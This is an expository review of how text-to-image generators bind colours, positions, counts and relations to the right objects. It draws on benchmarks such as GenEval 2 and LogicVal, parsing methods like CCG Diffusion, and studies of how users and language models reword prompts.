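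DALL-E 3 failed badly on the two prompts that contain pronouns, but the results don't show whether the pronouns were the cause. The key was not on the raven and the bell was not near the llama's tail, but Surge AI doesn't say whether either object appeared elsewhere in the pictures. A key in the woman's mouth would suggest that the model linked "its" to the woman instead of the raven, while a missing key would be an omission. Small objects in unusual places may also be hard to draw however the prompt is worded. A prompt without pronouns, such as "a llama with a bell on the llama's tail", would have been a useful control.

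### Using a parse to choose the reading

Leivada and colleagues also tested DALL-E 2 on attached phrases. For three such prompts, half the pictures were correct on average, even though a picture could match either reading. For "the man saw the boy in his car", two of the four pictures were acceptable, and the score did not depend on whose car it was. For "the man saw the lion with the binoculars", only one picture showed a man using binoculars to look at a lion. For "the boy saw the girl using a magnifying glass", three of the four pictures showed the girl using it, and none showed the boy doing so.

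Informal trials with Stable Diffusion XL in late 2023 also found little sign that the grammar of a prompt affected the images. The woman held the binoculars when the prompt was "the woman saw the man with the binoculars" and also when it was "the man saw the woman with the binoculars". Most of the pictures did not include a man.

*CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose one reading of an ambiguous prompt, then steers the picture towards that reading. It uses combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which gives every word a category that specifies what the word combines with and what the result is. "Blue", for example, has the category N/N, which means it takes a noun on its right and forms a larger noun.

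If the girl has the telescope, "with" has the category (NP\NP)/NP. It combines with a noun phrase on its right ("a telescope") and then one on its left ("the girl") to form a larger noun phrase. If the boy has the telescope, "with" has a different category, which attaches "with a telescope" to "looks at the girl". The software sets the category of "with", and the parser finds a structure for the rest of the sentence that fits it.

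The parse then affects the picture in two ways. The software rewrites the prompt so that it has only the chosen reading, either "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl". It also assigns the telescope and its holder to one half of the picture and the other child to the other half. During denoising, it adjusts the unfinished picture to reduce the average over these words of

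−log(share of the word's attention that falls in its assigned half).

If half of the attention for "telescope" falls on the correct side, the word contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with about 0.11 if 90% does.

Yamaki and colleagues tested 74 ambiguous prompts on two open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sana, with five pictures for each reading. They used two vision-language models to check whether each picture showed the requested reading. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed.

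| Generator and method | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Qwen3.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, original prompt | 63.0 | 55.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, reading added in words | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, CCG Diffusion | 75.3 | 70.9 |
| Sana, original prompt | 64.1 | 60.7 |
| Sana, reading added in words | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| Sana, CCG Diffusion | 82.7 | 78.6 |

With the original prompt, the generator draws the same picture for both readings. If each picture matched exactly one reading, the acceptance rate would be 50%. A rate of 63% means that GPT-6 Astra accepted at least 26% of the pictures under both readings, as could happen if both children had telescopes. These pictures get full credit without resolving the ambiguity, which makes the gains harder to interpret.

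For Sana, which uses a language model as its text encoder, nearly all of the gain came from the rewritten prompt. Without it, Sana's acceptance rate fell by 18 points, whereas removing the assignment to halves lowered the rate by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding a sentence such as "the girl has the telescope" to the original prompt helped less than rewriting the prompt, perhaps because the ambiguous sentence remained.

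The parse also improves the binding of attributes and relations. On T2I-CompBench++, Stable Diffusion's colour score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 and Sana's from 0.68 to 0.81. Scores for positions such as left and right rose from 0.11 to 0.31 for Stable Diffusion and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Sana. SynGen raised Sana's colour score almost as much, to 0.80. CCG Diffusion more than doubles generation time. It also needs access to the generator's attention maps, so outsiders cannot apply all of it to closed models.

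CCG Diffusion barely covers possessives. Its possession rule, taken from *Predicated Diffusion*, requires the owner to be present wherever the owned object is. The rule applies only to the subjects and objects of "have", "wear", "grasp" and "hold", so "the girl's hat" does not trigger it. It would suit a hat, which overlaps its wearer, but for "the girl's dog" it would push the dog inside the girl's outline. Placing the girl and her dog in the same half of the picture, as the method does with a telescope and its holder, seems more promising, but Yamaki and colleagues report no separate test of possessives.

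## Several bindings in one prompt

A picture matches its prompt only if it meets every requirement, so a generator can handle each requirement well and still fail most long prompts. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with human raters. They began with the older GenEval benchmark, which uses simple prompts such as "a photo of two backpacks", and had three people judge each picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) got 93.1% of the prompts right as written and 96.7% after a language model had expanded them. GenEval's automatic checks gave it only 75.4% for the prompts as written. The automatic scores for two colours given earlier therefore probably understate what newer generators can do.

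GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms (a count, a colour and an object), and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Raters checked each atom separately on half of the prompts. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right but only 31.0% of whole prompts.

Length accounts for only part of the fall from 93.1% to 31.0%. Counted the same way, GenEval's prompts have one to four atoms, yet Gemini got just 58% of GenEval 2's three-atom prompts right. GenEval 2's atoms are also harder. Counts go up to seven instead of four, some relations involve depth ("behind", "in front of") or action ("chasing"), and the templates combine words at random, which produces prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

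### What independent errors would predict

Suppose every atom comes out right with the same probability p, whatever happens to the others. A prompt with n atoms then succeeds with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.844, the average over the eight lengths is

(0.844³ + 0.844⁴ + … + 0.844¹⁰) / 8 ≈ 0.36.

The predicted 36% is close to the observed 31%, so most of the gap between atoms and whole prompts is what multiplying the success rates of moderately reliable steps would produce. The prediction fits less well at individual lengths.

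| Atoms in prompt | Predicted success (%) | Gemini's success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 58 |
| 4 | 51 | 58 |
| 5 | 43 | 42 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 31 | 18 |
| 8 | 26 | 20 |
| 9 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | 18 | 4 |

Each observed figure appears to be based on 50 pictures, so one picture changes it by two percentage points. Up to six atoms, Gemini does about as well as predicted (48.5% on average, against 47.5%). From seven atoms on, it does much worse than predicted (13.5% against 24.1%), and a gap that large across 200 pictures is unlikely to be chance.

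The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. The first is that all atoms are equally hard. This makes the prediction too high, because unequal success rates have a smaller product than equal rates with the same average. Two atoms at 84.4% both succeed 71.2% of the time, while one at 100% and one at 68.8% both succeed only 68.8% of the time. The second is that an atom is no harder in a long prompt than in a short one. The third is that errors are independent, although they probably cluster. If the sheep is missing, its colour and the jump over it are missing too. Clustering makes the prediction too low, because concentrating the errors in fewer pictures leaves more pictures perfect. The first and third assumptions push the prediction in opposite directions, so the near match for the overall average is partly luck.

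### Which atoms fail

The human ratings by type of atom show where the newer models make errors. Each figure is the percentage of atoms that raters marked correct when the prompts were not rewritten.

| Model | Object | Attribute | Count | Position | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| BAGEL | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
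| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The four models handle objects almost perfectly and attributes well, but all of them do poorly on counts and positions. They average 65% on verbs, although Gemini does nearly as well on verbs as on attributes. The verb percentages are consistent with a set of only 45 cases, so Gemini's figure could easily be off by ten points.

These rates make it possible to drop the assumption that all atoms are equally hard. Take a ten-atom prompt with three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions. Gemini's rates multiply to

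0.990³ × 0.914³ × 0.701² × 0.702² ≈ 0.18.

The result would rise to 23% if Gemini never made a mistake with an attribute, and to 37% if it never miscounted, so attribute binding is no longer the main obstacle for this model on prompts of this kind. Gemini's actual success rate at ten atoms was 4%, or two pictures out of 50, so unequal difficulty does not explain the shortfall on the longest prompts.

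Prompt-level accuracy is also a poor measure of binding errors in the strict sense. Kamath and colleagues say that many attribute errors occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects, which is a binding problem. A wrong count usually isn't one. Drawing five pigs instead of three is a binding error only if the five belonged to something else in the prompt, as when "three pigs and five sheep" becomes five pigs and three sheep. The published scores do not separate these swaps from other wrong counts.

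Counting also seems to get worse as scenes become more complex. Marjit and colleagues found that even the strongest generators counted much less reliably as prompts added objects and attributes.

### Do requirements interfere with one another?

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, make a stronger claim than the independence calculation does. Their survey of research on counting, spatial relations and negation (what a picture must leave out) argues that requirements interfere, so that prompts which combine them fail more often than the separate failure rates imply. They define the ratio

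ρ = F / (F_count × F_spatial × F_negation),

where F is the probability that a picture satisfies the whole prompt and the other three terms are the success rates for each kind of requirement. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a ratio below 1 means interference, which they call pronounced below a threshold such as 0.75.

In the survey's example, three requirements each succeed 70% of the time. If they were independent, all three would succeed together 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, but the example puts the joint rate at about 20%, so ρ is about 0.58. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not come from an experiment. The survey cites the original 2023 T2I-CompBench paper for the general claim that ρ is below 1 and gives no measured values of its own.

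GenEval 2 offers a rough test. For each of five generators, the table shows observed success divided by the success predicted by applying the earlier calculation to that generator's atom-level accuracy.

| Model | Atoms right (%) | Predicted prompts (%) | Observed prompts (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 45.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| BAGEL | 71.7 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
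| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 30.5 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 35.8 | 31.0 | 0.9 |

Three of the five models do better than they would if atoms succeeded independently, but the weaker models may still have interference between atoms. SDXL got 24% of three-atom prompts completely right, while its average atom rate predicts 9%, so its atoms must succeed far more often in short prompts than in long ones, a difference hidden by averaging over all lengths. For Gemini, the ratio is about 1 up to six atoms and about 0.56 beyond that, which is close to the survey's invented example.

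The result depends on where the separate rates come from, which the survey's formula doesn't specify. If they come from the combined prompts themselves, as in GenEval 2, a ratio below 1 means that the model is less likely to satisfy one requirement when it satisfies another. If they come from prompts with a single requirement, a ratio below 1 can also mean that each requirement is harder to satisfy when combined with others. Users would notice no difference between the two problems, but the remedies might differ.

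### Rules that cover a whole scene

*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested requirements alone and in combination. The scenes contain three to nine cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and two materials, spread over four regions of the picture. A logic program generated the requirements and determined whether any scene could satisfy them. Two of the researchers recorded every object in each picture without seeing its prompt, and the program checked their records against the requirements.

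The requirements fall into nine classes. Three concern single objects, four concern relations between objects, and two concern numbers. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each proprietary model got right in seven of these classes.

| Kind of requirement | Example | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini-3-Pro-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects (three classes) | No object is a sphere | 72–75 | 91–98 |
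| Conditional rule about relations | Only red objects may be to the right of another object | 30 | 53 |
| A partner for every object of a kind | Every cube has a sphere behind it | 20 | 67 |
| Number of objects | At least three objects are red | 58 | 87 |
| Comparison of numbers | There are as many spheres as red objects | 40 | 100 |

The best model falls from 98% on the easiest single-object class to 53% on conditional rules about relations. The example in that row shows why such rules are hard. Every object except the leftmost one is to the right of something, so all but one object must be red, but the prompt only implies this. A model can draw a red cube to the right of a blue sphere, which seems to match the prompt, and still break the rule elsewhere in the scene. For the template behind this example, GPT-Image-2 got none of five pictures right and Gemini-3-Pro-Image got one.

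These failures are only partly about binding, because a generator that keeps every stated assignment still has to determine which objects the rule covers. When Abraham and colleagues spelled out the scope of each rule, GPT-Image-2's overall score rose only from 58% to 61%, and the other models' scores hardly changed.

Every LogicVal prompt also states how many objects the scene should contain, and many failures come from getting that number wrong. Counting explains much of the gap between GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. On prompts with one further requirement, ignoring the total in scoring raises GPT-Image-2's success rate from 58% to 83%, but Gemini-3-Pro-Image's only from 85% to 89%.

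Combining requirements lowers success sharply. The table compares the observed rates with powers of the single-requirement rate.

| Requirements | Gemini: predicted | Gemini: observed | GPT: predicted | GPT: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 84.8 | – | 57.7 |
| 3 | 61 | 48 | 19 | 20 |
| 6 | 37 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

Gemini-3-Pro-Image falls below the prediction, as one would expect from interference, and GPT-Image-2 roughly matches it. But there were only 25 prompts with three requirements and 25 with six. A score of 20% on 25 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 39%, which includes the predicted 37%.

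The prediction is biased in both directions. It includes the requirement on the total number of objects several times, although each prompt states it only once, which makes the prediction too low. But about two thirds of the single-requirement prompts come from the classes on single objects and simple counts, while a prompt with six requirements draws them from six different classes, so at least two must come from the other five classes. That makes the prediction too high. LogicVal shows that current generators fail on long lists of rules much more often than on single rules, but its sample is too small to measure interference.

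The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, satisfied fewer than 4% of single-requirement prompts and none of the combined ones, even after fine-tuning on scenes of this type. Poor drawing explains some of these failures. Half of Qwen-Image's single-requirement pictures contained a deformed or unrecognisable object, compared with 14% for FLUX.1-dev and almost none for the proprietary models.

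Some prompts contradict themselves. In one, no object may be rubber or metal, although every object must be one or the other. The models had instructions to return an empty white scene in such cases. Gemini-3-Pro-Image did so for 23% of 129 contradictory prompts, and the other three models almost never did. Those three instead drew scenes that necessarily broke at least one requirement, and gave no sign of a problem.

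All these rates may somewhat understate how well the proprietary models perform. To save money, Abraham and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2 at its low quality setting, and they generated one image per prompt.

### Why GPT-Image-2 can still draw a crowded still life

The still life that Hu and colleagues left out of GenOlympiad as too easy seems to contradict LogicVal, because GPT-Image-2 got it right.

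The one recorded success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, because it is consistent with very different rates. The prompt contains 18 assignments (ten colours and eight relations), and a model that gets each one right 95% of the time would draw the whole scene correctly in 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, of its attempts. At 99% per assignment, it would succeed 83% of the time.

The still life and LogicVal also differ in the kind of requirement they set. Each relation in the still life connects two individually named objects, such as a pink eraser and a white bowl. No two objects share a name or a colour, so there is little to confuse, and putting the eraser in the bowl satisfies that requirement. A LogicVal rule about every cube applies to all the cubes the model draws, so one extra cube in the wrong place breaks it.

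The still-life prompt asks for exactly eight objects but names ten, so it is contradictory by LogicVal's standard, and a strict checker would have failed any picture of it. Hu and colleagues evidently judged the relations and ignored the total. LogicVal always checks the total, and wrong totals account for most of the points GPT-Image-2 loses on single requirements. The two results are consistent if GPT-Image-2 is reliable at assigning colours and places to a modest number of distinct objects, but unreliable at exact totals and at rules that cover a whole scene.

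GenOlympiad's prompts support this reading. Hu and colleagues made them hard by choosing requirements that leave no margin for error instead of adding more objects. Both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream failed to draw exactly 37 red candies on a table, a scene with one kind of object and nothing to bind except a colour. On the full set of 801 prompts, Nano Banana Pro met all the hard requirements in 23.9% of the prompts that the automatic evaluation could score, compared with 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5 and 10.2% for GPT-Image-2. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues kept a prompt only if a panel of five generators, including GPT-Image-2, did badly on it.

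Many of the prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, also require a calculation before anything can be drawn. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score on this type of task rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image generator could apparently draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what they contained. Its score on spatial and three-dimensional tasks, however, fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

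Hu and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write programs that draw the pictures. It met all the hard requirements in 40.8% of the tasks on quantity and precision, compared with 17.1% for Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator on those tasks. Image generators have no obvious equivalent of the counter that lets a program repeat an instruction exactly 37 times. However, the programs' pictures received lower aesthetic scores than those of GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro.

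### Newer generators and repeated correction

The human ratings for GenEval 2 cover models up to 2025. Later models have automatic scores, based on the geometric mean of a vision-language model's confidence in each atom. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 on this measure. Its successor, Nano Banana 2, scores 63.4 according to Wang, Zhao and colleagues in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), and *GenDAG* (2026) reports 81.0 for GPT-Image-2.

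That is a large improvement in about a year, but the measure gives partial credit, so 81.0 does not mean that GPT-Image-2 gets 81% of prompts completely right. Raters found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got only 31.0% of prompts fully correct, well below its automatic score of 44.6. The measure can be especially generous on long prompts. If the judge assigns a 99% probability of being correct to each of nine atoms and 5% to the tenth, the prompt still scores 73.

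Some systems now check their pictures and correct them. Wang and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to do this with Qwen-Image-2512 and a matching image editor. After each picture, the system receives feedback on which atoms failed, and it can then edit any earlier picture or start again. It can make up to five pictures and used 2.6 on average. The table shows the automatic scores.

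| | Overall | Object | Attribute | Position | Count | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 29.0 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 22.1 |
| With correction | 84.3 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 53.9 |

The tools could evidently produce most of the required combinations when they worked on one or two errors at a time. This suggests that the difficulty lies in satisfying every requirement at once, more than in drawing any particular part. However, the system submits whichever of its pictures scores highest on its own atom-by-atom checks, which closely resemble the benchmark's measure, so the final figure probably overstates its performance. The system still handles verbs poorly, though the automatic judge is much stricter about them than people are.

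Other systems gain less. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a language model plans and directs the work of an image generator. With the same generator, the system scored 52.6 when a Nemotron model planned and 65.4 when GPT-6 did. Adding *GenDAG*'s planner to GPT-Image-2 raised its score only from 81.0 to 84.1.

Wang and colleagues' experiments also offer some direct evidence of interference, because an edit that fixed one atom sometimes broke another that had been correct. They took 200 cases that were still unsolved after three pictures and allowed two more pictures for each. The average score was 50.2 when the system always edited the latest picture, 52.4 when it always edited the best one so far, and 55.2 when it could choose any earlier picture. Sometimes it chose a picture that was neither the latest nor the best, because that picture still had something right that later edits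 had spoiled.

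## How users and software reword prompts

A user who asks for a brown dog and a black cat but gets a black dog and a brown cat can seldom change the generator, so they usually reword the prompt. The table lists six common ways to do this. Researchers have tested some of them, while others are supported mainly by advice in guides.

| Repair | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun | "a raven with a key in its mouth" becomes "a raven with a key in the raven's mouth" | Indirect evidence from prompt logs |
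| Give each object its own clause | "There is a dog, and the dog is brown. There is a cat, and the cat is black." | Tests on ambiguous prompts |
| State positions | "a brown dog on the left and a black cat on the right" | Tests with mixed results; OpenAI's advice |
| Change the order of mention | If the dog is on the left, "the cat is jumping and the dog is sleeping" becomes "the dog is sleeping and the cat is jumping" | Tests on eight generators |
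| Correct the picture over several turns | "Make the dog brown and the cat black. Change nothing else." | Small tests; OpenAI's advice |
| Edit one region | Circle the dog and ask for brown fur there | OpenAI's advice and a demonstration |

The evidence is clearest for the order in which a prompt names its subjects. In editing tests by Zhang and colleagues, all eight generators assigned actions more accurately when the prompt named the subjects from left to right.

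Explicit positions are harder to judge, because a wording can seem to work for the wrong reason. Weide, Cruise and Hazelhurst (2024), in *The Language of DALL·E*, a British Council report, tested DALL-E 2 as a possible source of pictures for English lessons and exams. They took phrases about position from recordings of learners and used each phrase to request 20 pictures of a cat and a panda. Most phrases about left and right succeeded 25% to 65% of the time. "To the left" and "to the right" succeeded 80% of the time at first, but only about 50% of the time in 40 further pictures.

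When Weide and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 to put a cat above a panda, phrases such as "above" and "at the top" succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they asked for the panda on top, the model still nearly always drew the cat there. Anyone who had tried only the first version would have thought the phrases worked. Newer generators follow stated positions much more often, and OpenAI's current *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends specifying important placements.

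Giving each object its own clause separates the properties that a generator might mix up. In *Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025), a study of people who use the image generator Midjourney, one user added an hourglass to a picture of a book on a beach with the words "an hourglass is also in the sand", then made it a small hourglass in the next prompt. In the tests by Yamaki and colleagues, a similar addition to ambiguous prompts helped, but less than rewriting the whole sentence.

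Extra clauses can also make the image worse. Weide and colleagues built up a prompt describing a scene with a man, a dog, a duck and a mouse, and generated four pictures for each version. As the sentences became more complex, DALL-E 2 merged some of the creatures and left others out. The mouse hardly ever appeared until the researchers moved it to the front of the main clause, and then it appeared as part mouse and part man.

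Repeating a noun instead of using a pronoun removes doubt about what is meant, but the evidence that it helps is weak. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) compared Midjourney prompts whose pictures users had chosen to enlarge, a sign that they liked them, with all other prompts. The prompts behind enlarged pictures repeated words slightly more (a ratio of 0.040, against 0.035). This measure ignores function words such as "the", but it counts repeated style words as well as nouns.

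Correction over several turns worked for two of the 17 prompts in Davis's 2025 tests. Luck may explain some successes of this kind, because a generator draws a different picture each time it receives the same prompt. If it gets a prompt right with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of producing a correct image, the chance of getting at least one correct image in three attempts is 87.5%, even if the user never changes a word. To find out whether a rewording helped, a user would also have to resubmit the original prompt several times.

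OpenAI recommends asking for one change per turn and repeating the details that should stay the same. Its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, written for the previous models, warns that repeated edits can still alter those details. Wang and colleagues' self-correcting system had the same problem.

When editing one region of a picture, the user can point at an object as well as describe it. With GPT-Image-2.6, the user uploads the picture and a transparent overlay of the same size with the object circled. In OpenAI's example, both versions of the model turned a striped vase in a kitchen blue and kept the dried stems in it. One picture per version is too little to show how reliable this is, but the method suits binding errors well because a circle can pick out one dog among several that fit the same description. If every other pixel has to stay the same, OpenAI recommends pasting the edited part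 into the original picture.

### What people change in practice

Prompt logs show how users change their prompts, but not why. In *Collaborative Generative AI*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) sorted prompts from Stable Diffusion's public chat server into about 100,000 sequences of related prompts. The average sequence contained 6.9 edits. Users replaced words in 47.0% of edits, added words in 29.9%, deleted words in 21.1% and reordered words in 2.0%.

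These categories hide many possible binding repairs. Zhu and colleagues removed function words before comparing prompts, and standard lists of such words include "its", "on" and "under". Changing "on the table" to "under the table" would therefore go undetected, and replacing "its" with "the raven's" would look like adding a new detail.

Lin compared the last 50 prompts that each of 500 regular users wrote before the release of Midjourney V4 in November 2022 with the first 50 that each wrote afterwards. The average prompt grew by about 3.3 words, from 19.6. Users wrote more colour words, which V4 interpreted better than V3 did, and fewer words such as "realistic" and "detailed", because V4's pictures already had these qualities.

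About a third of the added words were function words, as users moved from lists of keywords to sentences. In Lin's illustration, "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table" becomes a sentence about a cat wearing a blue shirt. The list does not specify who is wearing the shirt, so the change adds that information as well as grammar.

Lin also estimates how much of the change in the pictures came from the prompts. Lin pairs a prompt written for V3 with a similar one written for V4, runs both prompts on both versions, and converts descriptions of the four pictures into vectors. Changing only the prompt covers 73% of the distance from the old picture to the new one, and changing only the model covers 20%. The remaining 7% appears only when both change.

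The 73% figure almost certainly overstates adaptation. The paired prompts come from different sessions, and two prompts for a robot will usually produce different robots even if neither user has adapted. The method counts that difference as an effect of the prompt. It also measures how much the images changed, not whether they improved.

### Separating the user's contribution from the model's

A controlled experiment can compare the two contributions more fairly. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts in total. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to copy one of 15 target images. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs, such as one for a brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley.

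Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting, without telling them which they had. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth. The generator processed each prompt separately, so participants could not ask it to correct an earlier picture.

The score for the copying task was the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the generated picture and the target, averaged over ten pictures per prompt. For the logos, the language model GPT-4.1 nano compared nearly 21 million pairs of pictures, and a statistical model turned its choices into a strength score for each logo.

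To separate the two contributions, the researchers replayed prompts on the model that their writers had not used. Let p₂ be the prompts that participants wrote for DALL-E 2 and p₃ the prompts that others wrote for DALL-E 3, and let Q be the average score. The total gain then splits into two parts:

Q(DALL-E 3, p₃) − Q(DALL-E 2, p₂) = [Q(DALL-E 3, p₂) − Q(DALL-E 2, p₂)] + [Q(DALL-E 3, p₃) − Q(DALL-E 3, p₂)].

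The part in the first brackets is the model's contribution, because only the model changes there. In the second brackets only the prompts change, so that part is the contribution of adaptation.

| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model's contribution | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (92.7%) |
| Adaptation's contribution | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7.2%) |

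Adaptation accounted for about half of the gain in copying and about 7% of the gain in logo design, but both estimates are imprecise. In the copying task, the reported p-value of 0.024 for adaptation implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or about 6% to 90% of the total gain. In the logo task, the effect of adaptation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In both tasks, participants using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer than those using DALL-E 2 and reused more of their previous prompt. The extra words clearly improved the pictures only when there was a target to match. They also helped only if the model could use them, since prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better on DALL-E 2 than prompts written for DALL-E 2.

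Less skilled prompt writers also benefited. In the copying task, the total gain fell from about 0.022 at the low end of the results to about 0.010 at the high end. The part of the gain due to adaptation did not differ significantly between weak and strong results.

The logo scores depend heavily on the judgments of one small language model. Jahani and colleagues also asked people to compare about 19,000 pairs of logos, but the raters often disagreed too much with one another to provide a reliable check.

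The experiments did not isolate binding, and both generators are old. Participants could improve a copy by describing its style or framing, without making it clearer which object has which property. The copying score may also miss swaps because it compares single summary vectors. Similar vectors lost much of the binding information in Huang and colleagues' tests. The results are good evidence that wording matters when the user has a fixed target, but they don't show how many binding errors users can repair.

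### Automatic rewriting

Software can do some of this rewording for the user. The process usually has five steps:

1. The user writes a prompt.
2. The application combines the prompt with instructions that the user does not see, and sends both to a language model.
3. The language model returns a new prompt, usually longer and with more visual detail.
4. The image generator receives the new prompt and draws a picture from it.
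5. The user compares the picture with what they had in mind.

A binding error can now arise at step 3, before the generator draws anything. If the language model attaches "brown" to the cat, even a generator that binds perfectly will draw the wrong scene. A user who sees only the picture cannot tell which component caused the error.

By default, GPT-4 rewrote prompts sent to DALL-E 3 through its API. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Image generation*, the company's tool for GPT-Image-2 and several earlier models also "automatically optimizes text inputs".

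When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to improve users' first prompts, 68.5% of its edits added words, compared with 29.9% of people's edits. Raters found suggestions from three language models about as effective as users' own edits. But the models could not predict when users would change the subject of the picture, which they often did.

Kamath and colleagues measured how rewriting prompts affects results on GenEval 2. GPT-4o expanded the prompts, and people judged the pictures against the original wording. The table gives the percentages of atoms and of whole prompts that were depicted correctly.

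| Generator | Atoms: original | Atoms: rewritten | Prompts: original | Prompts: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-medium | 64.5 | 69.3 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| SD3.5-large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 80.4 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| BAGEL | 71.7 | 76.8 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 85.3 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 84.4 | 31.0 | 32.3 |

Rewriting nearly doubled FLUX.1-dev's score for whole prompts, mostly because single atoms succeeded more often. If atoms succeeded independently, an increase in their success rate from 67.0% to 80.4% would raise the share of perfect pictures from about 11% to 27%, which is close to what happened. Gemini's increase of 1.3 points is about five pictures out of 400, so it could easily be chance.

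Rewriting had a similar effect on the older GenEval prompts, which are simple. It raised FLUX.1-dev's human score from 73.1% to 95.3%, close to Gemini's 96.7%. The score rose even though CLIP, one of the model's text encoders, processes only the first 77 tokens and cut off the ends of many rewritten prompts. The lost text was mostly about style.

Kamath and colleagues did not test why some generators benefit more than others. Perhaps FLUX.1-dev works best with long captions like those in its training data, while Gemini already interprets short requests well. The content of the added text may also matter less than one would expect, since a single fixed sentence helped Zhai and colleagues' fine-tuned BAGEL.

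Rewriting had the opposite effect in the copying experiment. Participants whose prompts were rewritten by GPT-4 scored 0.0069 higher than those with DALL-E 2, while participants who had the better model without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher. Rewriting removed 58% of the better model's benefit, with a 95% interval from 40% to 76%. In the logo task it raised the benefit by 3.2%, which was not statistically significant. Jahani and colleagues had added a hidden instruction to leave the comparison group's prompts unchanged, but GPT-4 sometimes rewrote them anyway, so the true loss from rewriting in the copying task may be somewhat larger.

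The results from GenEval 2 and the copying task are compatible because the two define success differently. Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog on a floor" and the language model adds oak boards and evening light. These additions don't lower the score on GenEval 2, because raters check only for what the original prompt mentions. In the copying task, a participant is trying to reproduce a particular picture, which the prompt describes incompletely. If that picture shows grey tiles in daylight, the oak boards and evening light make the copy worse.

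Rewriting can also make it harder to learn from a failed attempt. When a participant changes one word, the software may also add different details, so the participant cannot tell which change altered the picture. This would matter most in a task like copying, where people improve by making small adjustments towards a target.

Rewriting helps binding most when it spells out an assignment already in the prompt. When the prompt is ambiguous, the language model's rewrite has to follow one reading, which may be the wrong one without the user noticing. The method of Yamaki and colleagues avoids this by letting the user choose the reading before the software rewrites the sentence. A system could also present the user with a clarifying question.

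### Formats that replace free text

Some of the ambiguity of English disappears if the user fills in fields instead of writing sentences. A common choice is JSON, a text format in which programs store data under named fields. A prompt for two animals could contain these entries:

- `{"id": "dog_1", "colour": "brown", "position": "left"}`
- `{"id": "cat_1", "colour": "black", "position": "right"}`

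Each colour is inside the entry for its own animal, so a reader cannot attach it to the other one. An entry can also refer to another by its identifier, so a hat with the field `"worn_by": "brother_1"` needs no pronoun or nested possessive. Software can check such a prompt for missing or contradictory fields before the generator runs.

The generator may still give attributes to the wrong objects. Unless it was trained on captions in this format, it processes the brackets and field names as ordinary tokens, and "brown" and "black" both influence each patch, as they do in a sentence. OpenAI's current guide does not present the format as a remedy. It says that short prompts, paragraphs, JSON-like structures and tags can all express the same intent, and that users should pick whichever is easiest to read and update.

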